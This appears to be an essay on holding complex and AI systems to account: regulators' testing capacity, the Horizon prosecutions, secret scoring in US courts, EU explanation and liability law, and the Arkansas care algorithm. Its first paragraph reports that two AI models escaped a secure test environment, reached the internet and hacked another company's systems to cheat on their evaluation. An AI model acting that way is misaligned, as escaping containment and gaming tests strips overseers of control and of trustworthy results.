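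An incident the week before Stan's article shows what the unit must be able to do. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then reached the internet and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. Formal access to such models is of little use to a regulator that wants to test them itself unless it has an environment at least as secure as the one that failed and people who can tell when a model is cheating.

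Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler did not consider them simple. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could do, had to answer additional questions about their obligations. The office had been very cooperative before August, and Mätzler takes the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

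Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, credits the office with being well prepared. This is mildly reassuring about its skills, since he has no obvious reason to flatter it in public. But the companies write the answers to the office's questions, and noticing what they have left out is harder than asking good questions.

The office has created some ways to learn about problems without relying on the companies. It launched a tool for complaints, another for whistleblowers and a channel through which businesses that build on a model can report problems with it. It also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing of models. But the same staff will have more material to read, and a whistleblower's report about a training method may be as hard to follow as the company's defence of it.

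It is too early to judge the results, since the requests were just over three months old by early December. A useful sign would be a case where the office's own test contradicted a company's documents and the company had to change something.

### Government testers in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments set up testing bodies before the EU's powers took effect, and designed them differently. Each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The British one, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is part of the government's science and technology department. The American one, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department.

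Neither the US nor the UK AI Safety Institute was set up as a regulator. They gained access to models through agreements with developers, but could not order a company to hand over a model or fine it for refusing. In late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This arrangement can work well while a company wants the government's good opinion. It also gives the testers a reason to stay on friendly terms with the developers whose models they test, much like McCarty's sympathetic agency.

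Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million in 2023, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff, roughly three times as many people as the EU's evaluation unit had in July 2026. But it started without the power to compel companies, which the European unit has.

The American position would change if Congress passed any of the three federal bills on frontier AI. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department can use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June, and doesn't have to wait for its testers' findings.

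The best recent argument for paying for government testers is that the British ones reported a break-in missing from Anthropic's account of its four incidents. A regulator who had read only that account would not have known about it.

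## Proving a case in court

Someone who sues over an AI system usually has to build her case from the other side's records, whereas a government tester can run an AI model herself. The person suing has to identify a defendant, obtain documents, show a fault, show that the fault caused her harm, and understand the experts, and complexity makes each of these steps more expensive.

| Stage | What complexity adds | Who pays first |
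|---|---|---|
| Identify a defendant | Several companies, each able to blame another | The claimant, who may also owe costs if she sues the wrong one |
| Obtain documents | Records in many formats, some held by suppliers | The claimant, who must know what to ask for, and the company that has to search |
| Show a fault | Software that only a specialist can examine | The claimant |
| Show that it caused the harm | Other possible causes to rule out | The claimant |
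| Understand the experts | Disputes about method that few outsiders can judge | Both sides, and the court |

Suppose a claim is worth €18,000 and the loser pays both sides' costs. If the costs come to €12,000, a claimant who cares only about money should sue if her chance of winning is above 12 ÷ (12 + 18) = 40 per cent. If complicated software raises the costs to €42,000, she needs a chance above 42 ÷ (42 + 18) = 70 per cent. Losing once might encourage thousands of other customers to sue, so the company she is suing can sensibly spend far more than €18,000 on winning.

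The prosecution is supposed to carry the burden of proof in a criminal trial, but a British rule of evidence shifted part of it to defendants who could not meet it.

### The Post Office and its Horizon software

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that later became part of Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office expected them to cover any shortfall Horizon showed. Sub-postmasters who disputed a shortfall still had to sign off the accounts to keep trading. Some signed figures they did not believe, and prosecutors then charged them with false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the loss and decided what evidence to disclose.

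Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal court to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section that year, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) recounts. Courts then fell back on a common-law presumption, which the Ministry of Justice describes in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that the computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. According to the Expert Witness Institute, a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing only that the software may not have been functioning correctly, and the other side must then prove that it was.

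The evidence needed to meet this seemingly low standard was in Fujitsu's files. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that sub-postmasters were neither IT experts nor forensic accountants, and calls rebuttal "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive". Many sub-postmasters also recalled the Post Office's helpline telling them that nobody else had such problems, so they had no reason to look for a pattern.

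Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for more of Fujitsu's records before her trial in 2010. The court let the trial go ahead without them. Her own expert could not test for faults that nobody had told him about. The jury convicted her of stealing about £75,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug in a newer version of Horizon and noted that it might affect court cases in which branches disputed the figures, but her lawyers did not hear of this.

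The presumption also encourages courts to rely on the computer's general reliability, when they need to know how often the shortfalls it reports are false. Suppose, with invented figures, that Horizon created a false shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000, while theft created a real one in one in 5,000. Across 3 million monthly accounts, there would be 300 false shortfalls and 600 real ones. The computer would be right 99.99 per cent of the time, but a third of the sub-postmasters with a shortfall would be innocent.

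According to Mayer Brown, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon.

It took a civil case to get access to Fujitsu's records of faults in the software. Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster from Wales, and 554 others sued the Post Office together, and the court held a separate trial on whether the software worked. The most important evidence was Fujitsu's Known Error Log, in which support staff described recognised faults and how to deal with them, and its PEAKs, which tracked individual incidents. The Post Office at first resisted handing over the error log, arguing among other things that it belonged to Fujitsu. The claimants' expert was eventually able to search more than 5,000 log entries and over 200,000 PEAKs.

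After reading the documents, the two sides' experts agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 distinct bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. One came to light in 2015 in Dalmellington, a small town in Scotland. A sub-postmistress was recording a delivery of £8,000 when the screen seemed to freeze. She pressed Enter several more times, Horizon counted the cash four times, and she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then searched its data and found 112 such duplicates at 88 branches over five years.

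In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that the original Horizon system was "not remotely robust", that the version introduced in 2010 was only slightly better, and that a later one was much improved. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. An appendix, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the system's faults and the years in which branches experienced them.

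The experts disagreed most about what the bugs could explain. The Post Office's expert used network-wide averages to estimate that the bugs accounted for only a minute part of the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected the calculation because the evidence did not support its assumptions. A judge with less experience of technical disputes might have found it persuasive, since it came from a qualified person and gave a definite number.

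Horizon was therefore mainly a case of secrecy under the access test. A competent person with the error log could have shown a court within a few days that the software produced false shortfalls. Proving years later which shortfalls at a particular branch were false would have been much harder. But the accused in a criminal trial does not have to prove that, and doubt about the software should have been enough for an acquittal.

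The claimants had needed a large group and outside funding to get this far. They settled for £57.75 million a few days before the judgment. Hyde (2026) says in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* that legal costs and payments to litigation funders significantly reduced what claimants received from such settlements. In this case, the claimants were left with about £12 million, or a little over £21,000 each. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending itself.

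The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute.

### Reform of the presumption

The presumption itself remained in place. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on it between January and April 2025. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as a calculated shortfall or an AI's output, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as a photograph. In speeches collected by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, quotes ministers from successive governments who resisted change because they feared it would slow the courts. Almost every criminal case now includes some computer evidence, and prosecutors would have had to prove each item.

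A team of academics, PROBabLE Futures (2025), proposed that courts examine complex systems more closely than simple ones and that prosecutors carry the burden of proof. A prosecutor would then not have to prove that a car park's clock was right. Someone would still have to decide which systems count as complex, and Horizon might not have looked complex, since it appeared to be adding up stamps and pension payments.

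Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an amendment from Baroness Chakrabarti that would have removed the presumption. Courts could then have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026. Lord Arbuthnot, who had met the minister, had the impression that she wanted to address the issue through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how cases are run, rather than through a statute.

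He also read out comparisons from a letter the minister had sent him. French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and that nobody has altered it. German courts rely on a system's output only if the system has satisfied a formal testing procedure, and Indian law lays down strict steps for authenticating such evidence. He said the criminal courts in these countries had not come to a standstill. This answers the fear of delay only weakly without figures on how long the checks take or how often anyone enforces them.

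Progress through the rules looked slow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee met ten days after the debate, but the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 20th March, 2026* (2026) record no discussion of computer evidence. Neither do the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026). In June the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter of common law. The presumption is also part of the common law, so the committee may be unable to remove it.

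New rules could still require prosecutors to hand over a system's error log without being asked, which would probably have helped Misra more than the repeal of the presumption. Such rules would not help people whose records have disappeared. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which Beamish said was faulty and relied on corrupted floppy disks. When he first raised the matter, the Post Office told him it had no information about the program. In March 2026 the first Capture conviction was heading to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. The defendant had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the outcome. If the records no longer exist, the case may depend on which side has to prove that the program worked.

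Funding makes the imbalance worse, because a private prosecutor can recover its costs from public funds at close to commercial rates, while legal aid pays defence lawyers much less. A committee of MPs had asked the government in 2020 to address the disparity, and the minister told the same debate that she agreed with the principle.

In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has also hesitated, and in May it held back a proposed federal rule, Rule 707, for further study. The rule would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert to explain it. According to the National Law Review, that party would have to show that the output rested on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system had applied those methods reliably to the facts. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) objected that such a rule envisages doing without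 experts at all. There may be no single witness who can explain an AI system, and the cost of challenging it falls on the defence.

### Secret scores in Wisconsin and Houston

Sometimes the company that owns a system will not let either side see how it works. Two American courts faced this problem within a year of each other and reached different results.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica investigated. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk for reoffending. The judge referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Loomis appealed because the maker of COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not challenge how the tool had weighed the facts about him.

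In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, which were the inputs, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that courts may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports to the judge must also carry written warnings that the method is secret, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk, and that it needs regular checking.

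A judge who reads a warning of this kind learns that a score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. She can ignore the score, in which case the report need not contain it, or give it some weight without knowing how much it deserves. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The company had asked to file a brief explaining the tool, and the majority had refused.

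In the Houston case, the city's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that compares the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with that of pupils elsewhere. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores. The teachers' union sued. Its expert got limited access to the code under a confidentiality order but could not reproduce the scores, and the district had not checked them.

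In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, ruled that the teachers' claim could go to trial. A score might be wrong because of a typing mistake or a fault in the code, and a teacher without access to the data and method had no way to find out. The district had told staff that correcting one teacher's data would mean running the analysis again for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change every other teacher's score. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". It is an example of interdependence in La Porte's sense, and it gave the district a financial reason to leave a known error uncorrected.

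Smith did not order SAS to reveal its method. He wrote that if a public body makes such important decisions with a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees. The ruling is a modest precedent because it only allowed the case to go to trial, and the parties settled before a trial took place.

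The two cases are not direct opposites, because their facts differ. Loomis's score was one consideration among several, and he could correct a mistake in his record, whereas a Houston teacher could lose her job over a number she could not check. Still, it is odd that Loomis, who faced prison, got only a warning about the score, while the teachers got a rule they could use. The Houston approach suits complex systems better because a court can follow it without understanding the software. The court has to find only that the person affected cannot check the result, and the public body must then choose a method that person can check or stop relying on the score.

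*Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a court case in West Virginia involving a 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities. Her Medicaid support fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. The reduced amount was too little for her to go on living in her family home. The court found that the contractor had disclosed neither the factors the algorithm used nor a reason for her result, and that this created an unacceptable risk of error.

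### What an explanation has to contain

European data protection law offers another way to obtain evidence. A case about a €10-a-month phone contract in Austria settled much of how this works. A phone company refused the contract to a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that conclusion. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but the agency said that its method was a trade secret.

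In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that a credit agency must explain to a person it has scored the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because the person could not understand the decision from either. The court suggested that telling the person how much the outcome would have changed if their data had been different might be enough.

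In CK's case that could mean a sentence such as "with an income of €1,900 instead of €1,600, you would have passed" (the figures are invented). A company can produce such a sentence by changing one number and running the model again, even if no one can follow the model's internal workings, so complexity is a weak excuse for withholding it. But the sentence would still be true if the model had used somebody else's debts by mistake. To find that mistake, CK would also need to see the data about her, which she can request under the same article.

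If a company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's and decides how much the individual may see. A country may not decide this in advance by always putting trade secrets first, as an Austrian provision had tended to do. But the official who decides may have to read a credit model without help from the claimant's expert, so the regulator's staffing matters here too.

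An earlier ruling extended the duty to companies that supply scores. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the lender could have said that it did not know how the score was produced, and the agency could have said that it had not decided anything.

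### A claim under the new Product Liability Directive

People harmed by a decision may want compensation as well as information about it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies pay for harm from defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

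A claimant under either directive has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. She does not have to show that anyone was careless. The new directive changes how she can prove her case.

In a hypothetical case, a baker in Lisbon with diabetes buys an insulin pump in March 2027. She photographs her meals, a model estimates the carbohydrate in them, and the pump gives her one unit of insulin for every 12 grams. On 14 June she photographs a lunch containing 60 grams of carbohydrate, which calls for 5 units, but the pump gives her 12 units. Her blood sugar falls so low that she collapses against an oven, and her burns cost her €18,000 in treatment and lost earnings.

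She can sue the pump's manufacturer without knowing that another company supplied the model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. If she can't identify any of them, she can ask the shop, which becomes liable if it fails to name one within a month. She can also sue the model's supplier, because the directive covers makers of defective components. Where several companies are liable, she can recover the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves. The work of tracing the supply chain therefore moves from her to the manufacturer, which knows at least its own suppliers.

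Next she needs the pump's records. To get them under the disclosure duty, she first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A hospital report and the dose shown on the pump's screen would probably be enough. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with measures to protect trade secrets. It can also require that the evidence be easy to understand, so that the manufacturer can't send her 40,000 lines of log. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective.

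Suppose it complies. The log shows that the model estimated the lunch at 144 grams, which divided by 12 gives the 12 units, and that the manufacturer installed a new version of the model on 1 June. In the 50 lunches before that date, she never received more than 6 units. In the ten afterwards, she received more than 10 units three times. The manufacturer replies that her photographs may have been blurred, and that the model works correctly in 99.8 per cent of the manufacturer's own tests.

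The directive gives her several presumptions to choose from:

| What she shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | It was defective |
| It malfunctioned obviously in normal use | It was defective |
| It was defective, and the harm is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, *and* a defect or a causal link is likely | Whichever of the two she could not prove |

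More than doubling a dose looks like an obvious malfunction. If the court is not convinced because the photograph really was blurred, she can rely on the last row by arguing that proof is excessively difficult. The directive's recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She does not have to prove the difficulty, but she must still show that a defect is likely, and the change after 1 June is good evidence for that.

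Causation is then fairly easy to prove, because a collapse from low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin. The manufacturer can rebut any presumption. If its log showed that she had given herself another 6 units by hand an hour earlier, or that she had photographed the lunch but not eaten it, she might well lose.

She still needs an expert, but the expert only has to read a log and compare doses, rather than analyse a neural network. If that cuts both sides' costs from €42,000 to €12,000, suing becomes worthwhile at a 40 per cent chance of winning instead of 70. The presumptions also improve her chance.

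However, people can claim compensation under the directive only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. Neither the father who fell 148 places on a council's housing list nor CK could use it. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, which are the harms that scoring systems in welfare offices and banks are most likely to cause.

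### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims that require fault under each country's own law. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

If the proposal had passed, the father could have asked a court to order the council or the tool's vendor to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If they refused, the court would have presumed that they had breached their duty of care. If he then showed a relevant fault, such as the vendor's failure to test the new version, the court could have presumed that the fault had influenced the ranking, provided this was reasonably likely. Claims could have covered any kind of harm that national law recognises, and could have been brought against the organisation using the system as well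 as its maker.

It would not have been enough to win his case. He would still have had to prove fault if the vendor disclosed its records, and to find a rule in his country's law that compensates people for losing a place in a queue. Europe mainly lost a common way to obtain evidence held by deployers. Claimants now depend on national disclosure rules, which are generous in some countries and very limited in others, and on what they can learn under the GDPR.

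### Whether firms pay for faults they did not commit

The objection to all such presumptions is that a firm may have to pay when nothing was wrong with its product, because it cannot prove this. The objection has some force, since presumptions apply when the facts are uncertain, and in some of those cases the claimant will be wrong.

That share depends on who can find out the truth. Suppose 100 people bring claims, and the product was defective in 60 of the cases.

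| | Valid claims that fail | Firms that pay wrongly | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant must prove everything | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Presumption, and the firm's records are good | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Presumption, and nobody can tell what happened | 5 | 30 | 35 |

These figures are invented, but they show that the objection is weak when a firm with good records can usually clear itself, because the presumption then corrects many more errors than it causes. The objection is strong when no records could settle the question, since the presumption then mostly moves the loss from injured people to firms. That may still be justified, because the firm chose to sell a product whose behaviour it could not reconstruct, and it can insure itself and spread the cost over its prices. But this is an argument about who should bear bad luck, and firms can fairly say that it has little to do with their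 conduct.

The requirement to show that a defect is likely should keep the numbers in the last row down if courts apply it strictly, but only some years of judgments will show whether they do. It is also wrong to call the compensation a punishment, because it involves no fine and no finding of blame. Manufacturers in Europe have been liable without fault since the 1980s, though mostly for products whose defects an engineer could examine.

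The objection is more persuasive inside the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, from a research project that Microsoft helps to fund, argues that it makes no sense to place all the responsibility on one member of the chain when several contributed to the harm. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each member's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. The paper is about regulation rather than compensation, and the directive partly addresses this concern by letting the injured person recover full compensation from one company, which can then claim from the others.

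In practice that company may be a small pump maker whose model comes from a developer a hundred times its size. The developer's training records are beyond the pump maker's accountability horizon, and a contract written by the developer may limit what the pump maker can claim back. The pump maker could then have to pay €18,000 for an error in a model it could not inspect. It can partly protect itself by testing each new version before installing it, as the housing tool's vendor should have done, and by refusing to buy a model without a right to the records. A small customer may not be able to negotiate that right.

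## Understanding and contesting a decision as a citizen

Most people who receive an unfavourable decision made with an automated system have no contract with the software's maker and never go to court. To get the decision changed, they have to learn that an automated system was involved, get the reasons, judge whether those reasons are wrong, and appeal. They may also have to find others in the same position, because some faults show up only when people compare their cases.

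| Step | What usually fails |
|---|---|
| Learn that an automated system was used | The letter comes from an office and mentions no software |
| Get the reasons | Staff don't know them, or a supplier calls them a trade secret |
| Judge whether they are wrong | She can check the facts about herself, but not the rule that turned them into a result |
| Appeal | Time is short, and the person hearing the appeal can't question the calculation |
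| Find others | Files are confidential, and each person assumes her case is unusual |

*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes how the American No-Fly List misidentified thousands of people with similar names, including military veterans and toddlers. The government would not say whether someone was on the list or give reasons for its decisions.

Fewer people remain at each step of an appeal, as with complaints to legislators. If 60 per cent of those remaining get through each of the first four steps, only about 130 of 1,000 wrong decisions end in a successful appeal. An office that judged its accuracy by successful appeals would miss the other 870 wrong decisions.

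### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, to pay for aides who help disabled people live at home. Until 2016 a nurse interviewed each person, filled in a 286-question survey and decided how many hours of help to give. The weekly maximum was 48 hours in a programme for elderly people and 56 in one for younger people, as Arkansas Online reported.

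In January 2016 the state merged the two programmes and let an algorithm set the hours. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*, federal officials had approved the merger on the understanding that the state would start using an objective tool. The state also argued that nurses' discretion had invited favouritism, although recipients said nobody had produced evidence of it. InterRAI, a non-profit coalition of health researchers, licensed the algorithm, and a software vendor implemented it. The algorithm used about 60 of the survey answers to sort people into 23 categories, each with its own number of hours. For some people, a score of three instead of four on a single item meant dozens fewer hours a month.

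Ethel Jacobs was 90, bedridden with advanced dementia, and ate through a feeding tube. Aides washed, dressed and fed her while her son was at work. The algorithm cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35, and 47 per cent of the people in the programme lost hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). Over five working days, her care fell from about nine hours a day to seven, less than most people's working day.

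Nurses told people that the computer had decided, and officials admitted that they did not know how it worked. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, had been getting complaints from people whose hours had suddenly changed. The mathematics behind the cuts came out only after he sued in federal court on behalf of Jacobs and others. Calo and Citron recount that he worked out what the algorithm was doing by comparing its code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked him for help. The algorithm counted a person whose foot had been amputated as having no foot problems, and it gave someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same hours as someone with quadriplegia alone.

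The mistake in Jacobs's case came to light almost by accident at the trial in October 2016, when De Liban asked Brant Fries, who had designed the algorithm and was giving evidence, to work out her category by hand. After a break, the state's lawyer told the court that there had been a mistake and the state would restore her hours. The vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had hurt about 19 per cent of recipients, though he did not consider the choice of version an error. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

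Under the access test, complexity did not hide the mistake from the state. Fries described 17 pages of complicated code, but he found that one person's result was wrong during a break in the hearing, using only her file. Any official could have asked him to check a few dozen files the same way before the cuts began. Complexity was a real barrier for Jacobs's son, who would have needed the code, the handbook and somebody able to read both.

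Appeals did not help much. At one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who argued over procedure. An appeal is unlikely to uncover a coding error if the official hearing it accepts the computer's category without question. Idaho had the same problem with a formula it built itself for a similar programme. A lawyer for the recipients recalled that appeals staff would look at a result and say that questioning it was "beyond my authority and my expertise" (*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a page from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan). A court later found that more than 18 per cent of the records behind the formula were incomplete or unbelievable. When the lawyers questioned the employees who had built it, each said that someone else was responsible.

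As in the Houston teachers' case, a court eventually stopped the Arkansas algorithm on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the formula was any good. The federal judge had ruled that the state did not give recipients adequate notice of how it set their hours. The state rewrote its letters to list which answers had changed since the previous assessment, and started cutting again. Seven recipients then sued in a state court, alleging an average cut of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In May 2018 the state-court judge barred Arkansas from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly, because its public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change.

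*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* separates four remedies that people often confuse: stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it, and preventing it. Jacobs got her correction quickly once the mistake came to light, but the state did poorly at prevention. De Liban writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the state's next system was technically simpler but found 30 per cent of the people in the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. Legal Aid had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. The department later agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a suit over reduced and terminated services (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023).

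Calo and Citron conclude more broadly that an agency that can't explain its own decisions has given up the expertise that justified letting it make them. That seems right about Arkansas in 2016, but it counts against buying a tool nobody in the office understands, not against using formulas in general. A nurse's decisions are hard to contest too, since she may not be able to say why she gave one person 40 hours of care and another 46.

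### How well people think they understand things

A person is unlikely to ask how an office reached its decision if she believes she already knows. Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how well they understand how things work, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants in their research rated their understanding of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes.

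The effect is reliable for devices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three studies with a total of 607 participants, and feeling powerful had only a small influence on it. One likely cause is that people mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a wireless speaker works when they want to know which button to press. Caseworkers who use a scoring screen every day could easily make the same mistake.

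Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, extended the method to public policy. They asked 198 Americans about six policies, among them a flat tax and a trading system for carbon emissions. After each participant explained how two of the policies would work, average self-rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7. Among the 87 who had also stated their positions beforehand, views became slightly more moderate, with the average distance from the neutral midpoint falling from 1.41 to 1.28 out of a possible 3. In a second experiment, people who listed reasons for their opinion did not become more moderate. The finding suggested an easy way to reduce political overconfidence, and it became well known.

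The drop in self-rated understanding has replicated better than the moderation of positions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the later experiments with 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again said they understood less after trying to explain a policy, but their positions did not become more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, did not find the moderating effect either.

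The drop in self-rated understanding after people try to explain something may reflect general modesty rather than awareness of the particular gap in their knowledge. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) ran three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people, and found that trying to explain how a zip works also made people say they knew less about how snow forms.

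The replications may have failed because people are stubborn, or because someone's view of a flat tax depends mostly on who she thinks ought to pay, so learning that she can't describe the mechanism gives her no reason to change it. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is even partly right, failing to understand how a policy works disqualifies people from judging it less often than Fernbach and colleagues implied.

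### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An office that wants to be transparent will usually explain its decisions, whether or not the law requires it. But recent experiments provide only modest evidence that explanations help ordinary people notice when an AI system is wrong.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants were right 65.5 per cent of the time when they first answered on their own, and 72.3 per cent of the time after seeing an AI's suggestion and its explanation. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the suggestion, which might have produced most of the gain by itself.

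The study's best evidence came from a failed attention test. The researchers had hidden the test in one of the explanations, and participants missed it. In every one of those trials, the AI had agreed with the answer they had already given. Participants also took only a little over half as long to decide when the AI agreed with them. The researchers wondered whether people study an explanation closely only when the AI contradicts them. If so, someone whose claim is refused will probably read the decision letter carefully, while someone who is overpaid by mistake may not look at the reasons until asked to return the money.

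Explanations may have more effect when they draw attention to something people can judge. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people without legal training decided whether to grant parole. Each made 8 decisions unaided and 16 with an AI recommendation to grant or deny it. The cases were balanced by sex, ethnicity and whether the prisoner had reoffended. Information about fairness led participants to make fairer decisions.

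These participants were all deciding about somebody else or about a puzzle, not contesting a decision about themselves. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) comes closer. In that study, lay people read scenarios in which, for instance, an AI system had turned down a woman's loan because of her credit score and financial history, then judged different styles of explanation. But people can like an explanation that is wrong, and they may be less likely to appeal if it is well written. An experiment on contesting decisions would give people refusals, some of them mistaken, let them appeal through a process that takes some time, and count how many mistaken and how many correct refusals they challenged.

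*Show me the evidence* (2026) used a design with some of these features. It varied whether an AI fact-checker was right and how certain it claimed to be, and showed participants evidence along with its verdict. Participants could also choose to do more research and say whether they did so because the AI was wrong or because they needed more information. A claimant rarely has these options. Jacobs's son could have read a fluent explanation of her category and still not known that the software had ignored diabetes. He might have noticed if he had seen the conditions it counted listed next to those in her medical file.

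### Why more disclosure often goes unread

Governments can also publish descriptions of their systems for everyone, but *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), by the economist Anthony Downs, gives a reason to expect few readers. Learning about public affairs takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election, so most voters gain nothing for themselves by becoming well informed. This is called rational ignorance because it comes from a sensible use of time.

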